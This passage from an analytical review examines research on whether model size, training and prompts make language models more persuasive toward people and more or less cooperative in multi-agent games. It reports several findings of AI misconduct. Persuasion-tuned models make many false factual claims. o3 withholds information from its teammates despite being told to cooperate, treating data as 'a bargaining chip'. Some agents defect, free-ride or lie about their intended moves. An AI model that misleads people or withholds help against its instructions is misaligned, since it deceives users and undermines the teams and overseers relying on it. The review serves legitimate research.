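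This is the best evidence for the position. Post-training was the same for every model, the interval is narrow, and the smaller models had no obvious disadvantage except size. The trend also showed no clear sign of levelling off. A flexible curve did not predict the results of models left out of the fit significantly better than a straight line did. If larger models persuaded people only by being more coherent, we would expect the gains to fade once all the models could hold a sensible conversation.

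The 1.83-point gain in conversation is smaller than the 2.9-point gain in the message experiment, but this doesn't show that size matters less in conversation. The 2.9 points are for ten times the parameters, while the 1.83 points are for ten times the training compute. When developers train larger models on more text, as they often do, ten times the parameters means more than ten times the compute. The message experiment also included many very small models, some of which often failed to produce a usable argument, and this may have made its trend steeper. The intervals for the two estimates also overlap.

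Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimated trend is close to zero, at 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes a gain as large as the one among the open models, but a direct test found a significant difference between the two trends.

| Model | Estimated training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
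| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 |

The compute figures are outside estimates because the developers do not publish them. Still, the newer GPT-4o was significantly more persuasive than two models that probably took several times as much compute to train. In a direct comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.19 points that the researchers' overall trend predicts for a model with a hundred times the compute of the leading models.

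The larger of two released models therefore won't necessarily be more persuasive. This is consistent with the result for the open models, because differences in post-training can easily have a larger effect than size.

### Training for persuasion

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o shows that post-training matters, but not which kind helps. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two post-training methods on the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

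The reward model described earlier, which picks among a model's draft replies, increased the persuasiveness of the two Llama models by 2.32 points on average, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The larger model is about fifty times the size and trained on the same amount of text, so it took about fifty times as much compute. The trend among the open models would give it an advantage of 3.1 points, which is about what the smaller model gained from choosing among drafts.

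The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) says that developers can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. This is a little misleading, because the extra persuasion came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, and not from fine-tuning the small model. The small model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote at least a dozen drafts of every reply, and the much larger reward model picked one.

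The same method improved commercial models less, adding an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

The other method was supervised fine-tuning, which Hsing and colleagues also used for their seed agent. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 9,270 conversations that were especially successful at changing people's minds and trained the Llama models to imitate them. The gain of 0.26 points was not statistically significant.

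This is a problem for the view that a model can learn to persuade by copying good examples. These examples had a record of changing minds, unlike the seed agent's. One possible explanation is that conversations often succeed because the listener is easily persuaded, and a model learns nothing from that by imitating the conversation. However, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations.

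### Facts and moral appeals

The prompt mattered too. In each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight prompts at random. In the plainest, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In the other seven, they added a strategy, such as telling stories, citing what other people believe, or presenting as many facts as possible.

The prompt that asked for facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt. Two strategies did significantly worse than the plain prompt: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before making a case. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about a person added less than half a point.

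The way the seed agent reframes objections and appeals to everyone's welfare seems similar to the two unsuccessful strategies. The comparison isn't exact, because the seed agent can usually appeal to its teammates' instructions instead of guessing at their moral values. But it suggests that the strategies that persuade a team of Qwen3-14B agents may not persuade British adults.

The number of factual claims seems to be what persuades people. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the researchers could explain across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

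Larger models tend to know more, which may be one reason they persuade better. That knowledge would give them much less of an advantage in the Red-Black Game, where all the agents can see the payoffs and there is little else to know.

### AI against expert persuaders

Recent models have become more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint that has since been revised, compared six models with several groups of human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

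The AI models beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and had been paid to research them for about eight hours. After another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

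The main analyses pool the six models and don't compare them by size, so these results don't show that persuasion grows with scale, though they are sometimes read that way. All six models are proprietary, and developers rarely publish the parameter counts of such models. The researchers say that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best, but the experiment can't show whether that was due to its size, data or post-training.

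Models have clearly made progress since 2024, when none of the 24 models in the message experiment wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones. But models have changed in many ways since then, and the newer experiments used conversations, stronger prompts and different listeners.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

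The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver, rather than from special skill in argument. Every language model can write long replies quickly, so in a team of agents this ability would not by itself give one agent an advantage over another.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

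### The loss of accuracy

If persuasion depends on making many factual claims, a model may start making false ones. In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

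When the newer GPT-4o was prompted for facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Overall, it was about 13 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. The reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

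The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI's summary of the work, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model trying to pack in more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material.

In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners were about as likely to suspect a persuader of making things up whether few or many of the persuader's claims were false.

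Size was an exception to the general pattern. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This is a point in favour of scale, because making a model more persuasive by enlarging it may not lead to more false claims. But the accuracy advantage did not carry over reliably to commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5.

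## The case that more capable models can be worse teammates

A model that argues well may still be a bad teammate if it keeps useful information to itself or leaves the hard work to others. Several studies have found capable models behaving uncooperatively, in some cases more than weaker ones. These studies are the evidence for the third position, that greater capability, and stronger reasoning in particular, can make a model less cooperative.

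### When helping is free

The most surprising results come from a setting where agents lose nothing by helping each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of the same model in a simulated company for twenty rounds. The agents start with different pieces of information, 100 in all, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, and it keeps a copy of any piece it sends.

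The instructions tell every agent to cooperate with the others to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Sending information therefore raises the total without changing the sender's own revenue, so this isn't a social dilemma. A selfish agent would have no reason either to help or to refuse.

The best policy is simple. An agent asks for everything it lacks, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it can. Because answers arrive before its next turn, an agent can finish its two tasks every two rounds, and ten agents can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in a game. A scripted version of this policy finished 204, which Yadav and colleagues use as the ceiling.

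OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of that ceiling, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Between Google's two models, the more capable one did better, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 31%. Across all eight models in the study, capability did not significantly predict performance (the correlation was 0.16). The researchers measured capability by rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows that a more capable model can be a much worse teammate, but it can't establish that capability generally makes models worse teammates.

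### Unable or unwilling

A team can fail because its members won't share, or because they ask for the wrong things and forget to submit their work. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, so a low score should indicate unwillingness to share. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the agents decided what to ask for and when to submit, so a low score should indicate incompetence.

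| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

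Three OpenAI models (o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini) did very well when answers came automatically and very badly when they had to supply the answers themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models understood the task and withheld information anyway. A search of the agents' private notes from each round supports this for o3. It used the language of withholding or bargaining in 39% of its notes and described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the environment was for sale. The same search found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

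Each task needs four pieces, so some withholding can do a lot of damage. In the ordinary game, o3 answered about 60% of requests. At that rate, if each piece has one holder, all four arrive on the first attempt only 13% of the time.

But unwillingness doesn't explain all the results in the table. Automating the requests gave the agents less to do, yet o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17% and GPT-5-mini's from 39% to 19%. In that version, o3-mini still answered 77% of requests, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, and o3 submitted only 43%. Failing to submit a finished task isn't withholding, and o3-mini's notes contained almost no bargaining language. The volume of automatic requests may have distracted the agents from their own work.

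o3 and o3-mini scored nearly the same, 15% and 17%, in the version meant to measure willingness. The best evidence that o3 was less willing comes from the ordinary game, where o3-mini answered 95% of requests.

### What made the agents share

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions raised o3's output by 83% and nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of what a task earns, nearly tripled o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, about half the ceiling. Hiding public notices, the other agents' revenues and the agent's own earlier notes had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini finished more than twice as many tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 finished 15% fewer, though its results varied enough between runs that the drop could be chance.

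According to the researchers, explicit instructions help models that lack competence, and bonuses help models that lack willingness. This fits o3, which gained much more from the bonus. It doesn't fit GPT-5-mini, which they class as unwilling but gained more from the instructions (99%) than from the bonus (75%). Perhaps GPT-5-mini did not infer that maximising the system's revenue meant sending what others asked for.

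### Reasoning and free-riding

When cooperating lowers a selfish agent's own payoff, better reasoning gives it a stronger case for refusing. In a public goods game, each of n players decides how much to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by m, which is greater than 1 but less than n, and divides it equally among the players. Each coin put in returns m coins to the group but only m/n, less than one coin, to the player who contributed it, so the game is a social dilemma.

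Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two studies of how reasoning affects cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free-riders in repeated public goods games. Li and Shirado (2025) observed that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas.

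One explanation is that the models reason correctly towards a selfish goal. If so, reasoning helps a model pursue its goal, and whether that makes it a worse teammate depends on the goal. A different kind of reasoning can support cooperation. In the GovSim experiments in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), agents shared a common resource. Yadav and colleagues note that the agents sustained it better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Selfish calculation also can't explain why o3 withheld information, because o3 gained nothing by doing so.

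Tewolde's own experiments suggest that reasoning isn't the only cause of defection. In CoopEval, a test that compares ways of supporting cooperation, six models played one another in games with partly conflicting interests. When they met only once and had no such support, the recent models consistently defected, with or without reasoning switched on. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, sometimes cooperated. The average score was 0.072, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation.

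The same models cooperated much more when the rules rewarded it. Repeating the game with the same partner raised the average score to 0.587. Letting agents delegate their decision to a mediator, whose actions can depend on who else has delegated, raised it to 0.695. Contracts, under which agents pay each other depending on their actions, raised it to 0.801. Showing agents how their partner had recently behaved towards others raised it only to 0.321, and adding the histories of the partner's former partners lowered it to 0.227. Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter.

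The models can therefore cooperate, and whether they defect depends on the conditions. They scored poorly in single games where defecting benefited them and nobody had asked them to be generous. The same models may behave quite differently in a team whose members share a goal or will meet again.

### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that greater capability does not reliably reduce cooperation across companies. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in coordination games, where players do well by making compatible choices, so they apparently had similar strategic ability but used it for different ends.

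A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning capability or generation did. Across generations, cooperation fell among OpenAI's smallest models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Switching reasoning on made little difference, changing cooperation by half a point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowering it by two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Red-Black Game is consistent with this, since a small open OpenAI model outscored GPT-5.2-Thinking.

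Some of Affonso's results contradict the third position. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated in 38.5% of cases, compared with 15.1% for the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-5 Mini cooperated in 6.3% of cases, which was also more than GPT-5 Nano. Anthropic's larger models, Sonnet and Opus, cooperated about 70% of the time, while its smaller Haiku models did so about 40% of the time. Affonso suggests that larger models may have more capacity to represent cooperative norms.

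The comparison between Anthropic's models is less informative than it looks, because they faced different opponents. Haiku played against other models, several of which rarely cooperate, as well as against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Sonnet and Opus played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing.

The opponents matter a great deal, because these models reciprocate. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 4.5% of the time after it had defected. If opponents cooperate in a share q of rounds, Opus's own rate should be roughly

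0.928q + 0.045(1 − q).

This comes to 71.5% when q is about 76%. If its opponents cooperated only 40% of the time, Opus would also cooperate about 40% of the time, which is Haiku's rate. So differences between their opponents could explain the entire gap between Haiku and Opus.

Differences in opponents can't fully explain the gap between OpenAI's models. GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 10.5% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so no opponent would bring it close to the larger GPT-5.4's 48.4%. But GPT-5.4 is also a later release, and OpenAI may have trained it differently. The comparisons between Mini and Nano are cleaner because both played the same opponents, and they favour Mini, the larger model.

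An average cooperation rate can also hide when a model defects. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round, but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round. This difference would matter a lot in the Red-Black Game, where the last round counts as ten rounds.

### When teams grow

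Newer models differ just as widely. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested 18 models on a game in which helping a teammate has a cost. Each agent chooses from several options and can see how much each is worth, but one is secretly unsafe. Only one agent can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up a small reward, and it can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds only if every agent picks the best safe option.

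In teams of two, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 78% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 never did. Among the open models, success did not consistently rise with size. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded 21% of the time, about as often as Nemotron-3 Ultra, which has 550 billion. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 1% of the time. Agents choosing at random among valid moves succeeded 12% of the time.

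Some of the failures were formatting errors, which don't show that an agent chose not to help. Fewer than half of the answers from Muse and Fable followed the required format, and the game can't read answers that don't follow it.

Larger teams separated the leading models further.

| Model | Agents paying to help, in teams of 2 / 3 / 4 | Team success, in teams of 2 / 3 / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
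| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% / 74% / 61% | 78% / 31% / 18% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 48% / 33% / 27% | 18% / 2% / 0% |

In teams of ten, Sol's agents still paid to help 96% of the time, but their teams succeeded only 69% of the time. Malenfant points out that this is close to the 66% we should expect if each agent independently chooses correctly 96% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Sol's agents were nearly as willing to help as in smaller teams, and the larger teams failed more often mainly because they had more agents who could choose wrongly.

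Opus agents paid to help less often as the team grew. All their answers were valid, so formatting errors don't explain the drop. They may have reasoned that paying is pointless unless everyone else also does their part, which is less likely in a larger team. Muse agents also paid less often in larger teams, and fewer of their answers were valid. In teams of ten, only 18% of them paid to help, and 13% of their answers were valid.

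Agents don't always become less cooperative in larger groups. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures how often nine models lie when they announce what they will do. It reports that their behaviour in each game was largely stable as groups grew from three agents to ten, and that in one game the share of lies fell by 8.6 percentage points.

Yadav and colleagues also doubled their teams to twenty agents. As a share of the maximum number of tasks each team size could finish, Gemini 2.5 Pro's output fell only from 79% to 73%, o3's stayed at 17% or 18%, and DeepSeek-R1's dropped by about half. The paper reports a collapse in efficiency, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the first figure is the share of completable tasks that agents submitted, while the second matches the number of finished tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for twenty agents.

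Although Sol was the best teammate in Malenfant's standard game, its help depended on the price. When the fee rose from 0.15 to 0.40 points, the share of its agents that paid fell from 99% to 4%. In a separate experiment with scripted partners, Malenfant varied the agent's own share of the team's reward, α. Helping earned the agent α points but cost it the fee, k, and a reward of 0.35 that it could otherwise have had. Helping therefore benefited the agent only if

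α > 0.35 + k.

Sol never helped just below the break-even point and always helped just above it. When helping would leave the agent worse off, Opus still helped 46% of the time and Fable 98%. All three answered questions about the payoffs perfectly. Sol was following the private objective the experiment assigned it, so its refusals were not a failure of reasoning or obedience. But such precise obedience helps a team only when someone has set the incentives correctly.

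Training could matter more than size, too. After supervised fine-tuning on scripted examples of successful play, the team success rate of SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 1% to 65%. The same kind of training did not help Qwen3.6-27B.

### Cooperating and persuading

Nearly all of these results measure an agent's disposition (whether it shares information, accepts a loss or defects) rather than its skill at changing a teammate's mind. In most of Affonso's games, the players see only each other's moves. The agents in Yadav and colleagues' company can exchange messages, but each team consists of copies of one model, so we can't tell how o3 would affect a team of more cooperative agents.

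The third position is therefore compatible with the second, since a larger model could be both less inclined to cooperate and better at persuading. Such a model might be very good at leading a team to defect.

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, came closer to testing influence. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Contestants built agents for five simulated settings, including haggling and collective action by workers, and the organisers tested them in new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. In some scenarios, a single contestant's agent joined a group that mostly followed another strategy, which is roughly the seed agent's position. An agent scores higher when more of the group cooperates, so getting others to cooperate counts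 as well as cooperating oneself.

Some agents did moderately well at negotiation, but they struggled with complex coordination that required them to persuade others or enforce norms. This gives some support to the view that persuading a group doesn't follow automatically from general ability. It isn't direct evidence about size, because contestants submitted only the code around the language model, such as memory and planning steps. The organisers did this partly to stop anyone from winning with a more powerful model. Some of the other characters also followed deliberately stubborn strategies, and a larger model might not have persuaded them either.

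## Did the larger models lack the skill or only the instruction?

The claim that size doesn't produce persuasive skill depends mostly on one comparison. Hsing and colleagues replaced the seed agent with a larger model on a team with four unmodified Qwen3-14B agents. They tried Kimi K2, which was the seed agent's teacher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model from Google whose size is not public.

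With a cooperative prompt, which adds an instruction to maximise everyone's welfare, Kimi K2 brought the team to a lower cooperation rate than the seed agent's 62.2%. Gemini also fell short with a vanilla prompt, which lacks that instruction, but did better than the seed agent with the cooperative prompt. In the text, Hsing and colleagues rank these results but don't give the rates for Kimi K2 or Gemini.

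Kimi K2's result suggests that a large model with a cooperative instruction can still be worse at persuading teammates than a small trained one. Gemini beat the seed agent without the seed agent's training, so that training isn't necessary, at least for Gemini.

### Gemini with and without the instruction

Only the prompt differed between Gemini's two trials, so Gemini must already have been able to lead this team towards cooperation. Without the cooperative prompt, it presumably used that ability less, or used it to argue for defecting. If it argued very well for defecting, that would also have lowered its team's cooperation rate.

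Other research makes it plausible that the models differ in disposition. In Tewolde's experiments, Gemini was among the recent models that consistently defected in one-off games. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of agents that gossip about one another's conduct, reasoning models cooperated when it benefited them and defected when that was the better choice whatever others did, while chat models often cooperated even when it was a poor strategy. If Gemini behaves like those reasoning models, a prompt that changes its goal should also change what it argues for.

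The vanilla prompt already included some cooperative instructions, though, since two of the three test scenarios set the combined total as the goal. The cooperative prompt repeats that goal more forcefully and adds that the agent would "rather be taken advantage of than take advantage of others", which counters the trade briefing's warning about being a sucker. It also specifies whose points count in the bare version of the game. Gemini therefore got a clearer instruction, and possibly some ready-made arguments to pass on to its teammates. But a clear instruction isn't always enough, as o3's poor results in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues showed.

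Gemini's win also doesn't prove that it argues better than the seed agent, because it may just vote more reliably. The earlier voting model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that the persuader votes to cooperate with probability v, and that its arguments have brought each of its four teammates to the point of voting to cooperate half the time. The team then cooperates with probability

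v × 11/16 + (1 − v) × 5/16 = (5 + 6v)/16,

where 11/16 is the chance that at least two of the four teammates vote to cooperate, and 5/16 is the chance that at least three do. If v is 82%, the earlier estimate for the seed agent, this comes to 62%, which matches the measured rate. If v is 100%, it comes to 69%. Gemini could therefore beat the seed agent by up to seven points with arguments that were no more persuasive. It probably couldn't have done so by voting alone, since a silent agent that always votes to cooperate would bring the team to only about 45%.

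Whether a prompted commercial model outperforms the seed agents may also depend on which release is tested. In the earlier version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues reported that their seed agents outperformed a prompted Gemini 3 Pro. In the later version, a prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the seed agent. The two tests may have used different prompts or settings, but if they didn't, one update to the commercial model was enough to reverse the result.

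### The instruction that Kimi K2 didn't get

Hsing and colleagues reply that a model doesn't learn how to deliberate from a prompt, and that a prompted proprietary model can't be deployed as a seed in the open systems they have in mind. The second point may be a good reason to prefer a small open model, but it doesn't show whether a larger one argues better. Later in the paper, they try to explain why "frontier models with cooperative prompts" do worse than their seed agent. That is true of Kimi K2, but it contradicts their own result for Gemini.

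Their reply does describe the cooperative prompt accurately. The prompt tells a model that everyone's welfare matters equally and that it should act on principle. It doesn't mention teammates, objections or persuasion.

A prompt can explain how to deliberate. Hsing and colleagues did this in the meta-prompt they used to produce the training data, where they told Kimi K2 to refer to earlier speakers' points and to be persuasive to its teammates. The seed agent learned from the replies Kimi K2 wrote with those instructions, then competed against a Kimi K2 that didn't have them.

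The comparison's greatest weakness is probably that it doesn't show whether the larger models lacked the skill or only the instruction. Kimi K2 can evidently write arguments meant to persuade teammates, because it wrote all of the seed agent's examples, but it may not do so unless asked. If that is why it fell short, fine-tuning trained the student to do by default what its teacher, Kimi K2, could already do on request, and a fuller prompt might have worked just as well for the teacher.

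Filtering made the comparison more uneven. The seed agent trained only on Kimi K2 replies that had passed the quality checks, and Kimi K2 could retry up to three times when a reply was in the wrong format. When Kimi K2 was on the team, nobody filtered its arguments before its teammates read them. The teacher and the teammate may also have been different versions of Kimi K2. Hsing and colleagues name the teacher as Kimi-K2-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, but refer only to Kimi-K2 when they describe the comparison.

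A simple further test would be to give Kimi K2 the meta-prompt, reworded for live play, and put it back on the team. If it then matched the seed agent, we could conclude that it had lacked only the instruction. If it still fell short, the case for training would be stronger, though the seed agent might also have an advantage because it is a modified copy of its teammates and may phrase things in a way that suits them.

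### How seven models ranked

Hsing and colleagues compared seven models to choose a teacher and a student. All seven apparently received the cooperative prompt, which appears in an appendix under the heading "Model Selection". The scores below are the two teams' combined points, out of 150.

| Model | Total parameters | Bare game | Climate | AI safety | Vaccines | Election | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
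| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.04 trillion | 150 | 150 | 84 | 138 | 114 | 127.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | not stated | 150 | 132 | 114 | 150 | 78 | 124.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 114 | 150 | −60 | 144 | 150 | 99.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 18 | 120 | 138 | 132 | 84 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30 billion | 150 | 102 | 36 | −6 | 108 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | not public | 150 | 126 | −60 | 150 | 24 | 78.0 |
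| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 150 | −120 | −42 | 138 | 0 | 25.2 |

The ranking doesn't consistently follow size. Kimi K2, the largest model, came first and the smallest came last, but the three models between 20 and 30 billion parameters finished in reverse order of size. Only two of the seven models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Qwen3-14B, belong to the same family. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored well above Qwen3-14B, but it had different post-training, and it is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion active parameters.

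The exact order of the scores is weak evidence anyway, because each score probably comes from a single game. In one game, every round adds 6, 0 or −6 points, multiplied by the round's weight, so the total is always a multiple of 6. All 35 scores in the table are multiples of 6, which would be very unlikely if they were averages over several games.

A single game is a noisy measure because round ten counts for so much. If both teams defect in that round instead of cooperating, the combined score falls by 120 points and the model's average over the five scenarios falls by 24, which is more than the gap between third place and sixth. Kimi K2 was chosen as the teacher on a lead of only 2.4 points over GLM-4.6V. Hsing and colleagues call Kimi K2 the only model without a negative score, but GLM-4.6V and Gemma-3-27B have none either.

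The table is more informative about instructions. With the cooperative prompt, Qwen3-14B got a perfect score in the bare game, so both teams must have cooperated in every round. Without it, and possibly against a less forgiving rival, teams of the same model cooperated in only 24.8% of rounds across the three test scenarios. But the prompted model scored −120 in the climate version. An instruction can evidently be enough in one version of the game and fail almost completely in another, which is a reason to train a disposition to cooperate.

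All of this concerns how inclined the models are to persuade their teammates. Every member of a team apparently ran the same model with the same instruction, so there may have been nobody to persuade.

The scores do help to explain Kimi K2's later result. If the rival cooperated about as often as the team did, an average of 127 means that teams of Kimi K2 agents cooperated for about 92% of the game. Under the voting model, each agent then voted to cooperate about 78% of the time, slightly below the seed agent's 82%. With 78%, the formula above gives a cooperation rate of about 60% for Kimi K2's team, against 62% for the seed agent's. The lower voting rate would therefore explain a shortfall of only one or two percentage points. A larger shortfall would have to come from weaker arguments, or from Kimi K2 giving in when four Qwen3-14B teammates argued against it.

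### What the controls rule out

The seed agent might have done well only because fine-tuning improved its reasoning. To check, Hsing and colleagues trained a control adapter, another small correction to Qwen3-14B's parameters, on generic reasoning data. They put zero to five of these control agents on a team, as they had with the seed agents.

| Adapted agents on a team of five | Trained to cooperate | Trained on generic reasoning |
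|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 62% | 41% |
| 2 | 82% | 35% |
| 3 | 89% | 30% |
| 4 | 98% | 29% |
| 5 | 96% | 31% |

With several adapted agents, the difference is enormous. Neither fine-tuning in itself nor practice at reasoning can explain why teams of seed agents cooperate.

The result for one adapted agent is less clear. A single control agent raised cooperation by 16 points, over 40% of the seed agent's gain, although nobody had trained it to cooperate or to argue for cooperation. Its own vote explains very little of the increase. Teams of five control agents cooperated in 31% of rounds, which in the voting model means each voted to cooperate about 40% of the time. Replacing one unmodified agent with an agent that votes this way should raise the team's rate by only a point or two.

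The rest of the gain came either from what the control agent said in the discussion or from chance. Chance seems more likely, since adding a second and a third control agent brought the rate back down. But if chance can move one of these figures by about 15 points, it could also have moved the seed agent's 62%. If the gain was real, the fair baseline for the seed agent is the control agent's 41%, which reduces its advantage from 37 points to 21.

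As a second control, Hsing and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, neither of which involves understanding a teammate's worries. The cooperative training had barely changed the scores.

Even if training can make a model more persuasive without making it more capable, more capable models may still be more persuasive. The two controls don't test this, because both use the same 14-billion-parameter model. Researchers would have to compare models that differ in capability.

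The controls also can't separate the seed agent's disposition from its skill, because the control agent learned neither. Researchers could separate them by training a third adapter on the same cooperative votes but with dull arguments, such as a bare statement that cooperation is right. If this agent won over its teammates as often as the seed agent did, the persuasive writing in the seed agent's training data would have added nothing.

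### A test that would decide

The comparison includes only two larger models, which differ in much besides size. Comparing Kimi K2 with an unmodified Qwen3-14B when both have the cooperative prompt also bears on size, since neither had the seed agent's training. Hsing and colleagues report that both did worse than the seed agent but don't discuss which of the two did better.

When the training method was applied to a second, smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting seed agent raised cooperation among unmodified Llama agents from 62.7% to 97.0%. This is good evidence that the method works on more than one model. It can't show how the seed agent's size affects its persuasiveness, because the listeners also changed, and the new ones were already fairly cooperative.

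A decisive experiment would use several sizes of model from one family. Llama 3.1, for example, comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, though more than three sizes would be better. Researchers would start with models that had only learned to predict text and give them all the same general post-training, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their experiments on people. They would then make two copies of each and train one on the seed agent's examples.

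Every copy would join the same four unmodified teammates and receive the same instruction, which should explain how to argue as well as what to argue for. Otherwise a large untrained model could again do poorly because it lacked guidance. The simulation would always cast the persuader's vote for cooperation, so differences in how reliably it votes could not affect the result.

The researchers would measure persuasion by changed votes. Each teammate would vote privately before and after the discussion, and the researchers would count switches towards cooperation minus switches away from it. They would also run teams without a persuader and subtract whatever change occurred there. An easy first step would be to count the changed votes for Kimi K2 and Gemini, as Hsing and colleagues did for their seed agents.

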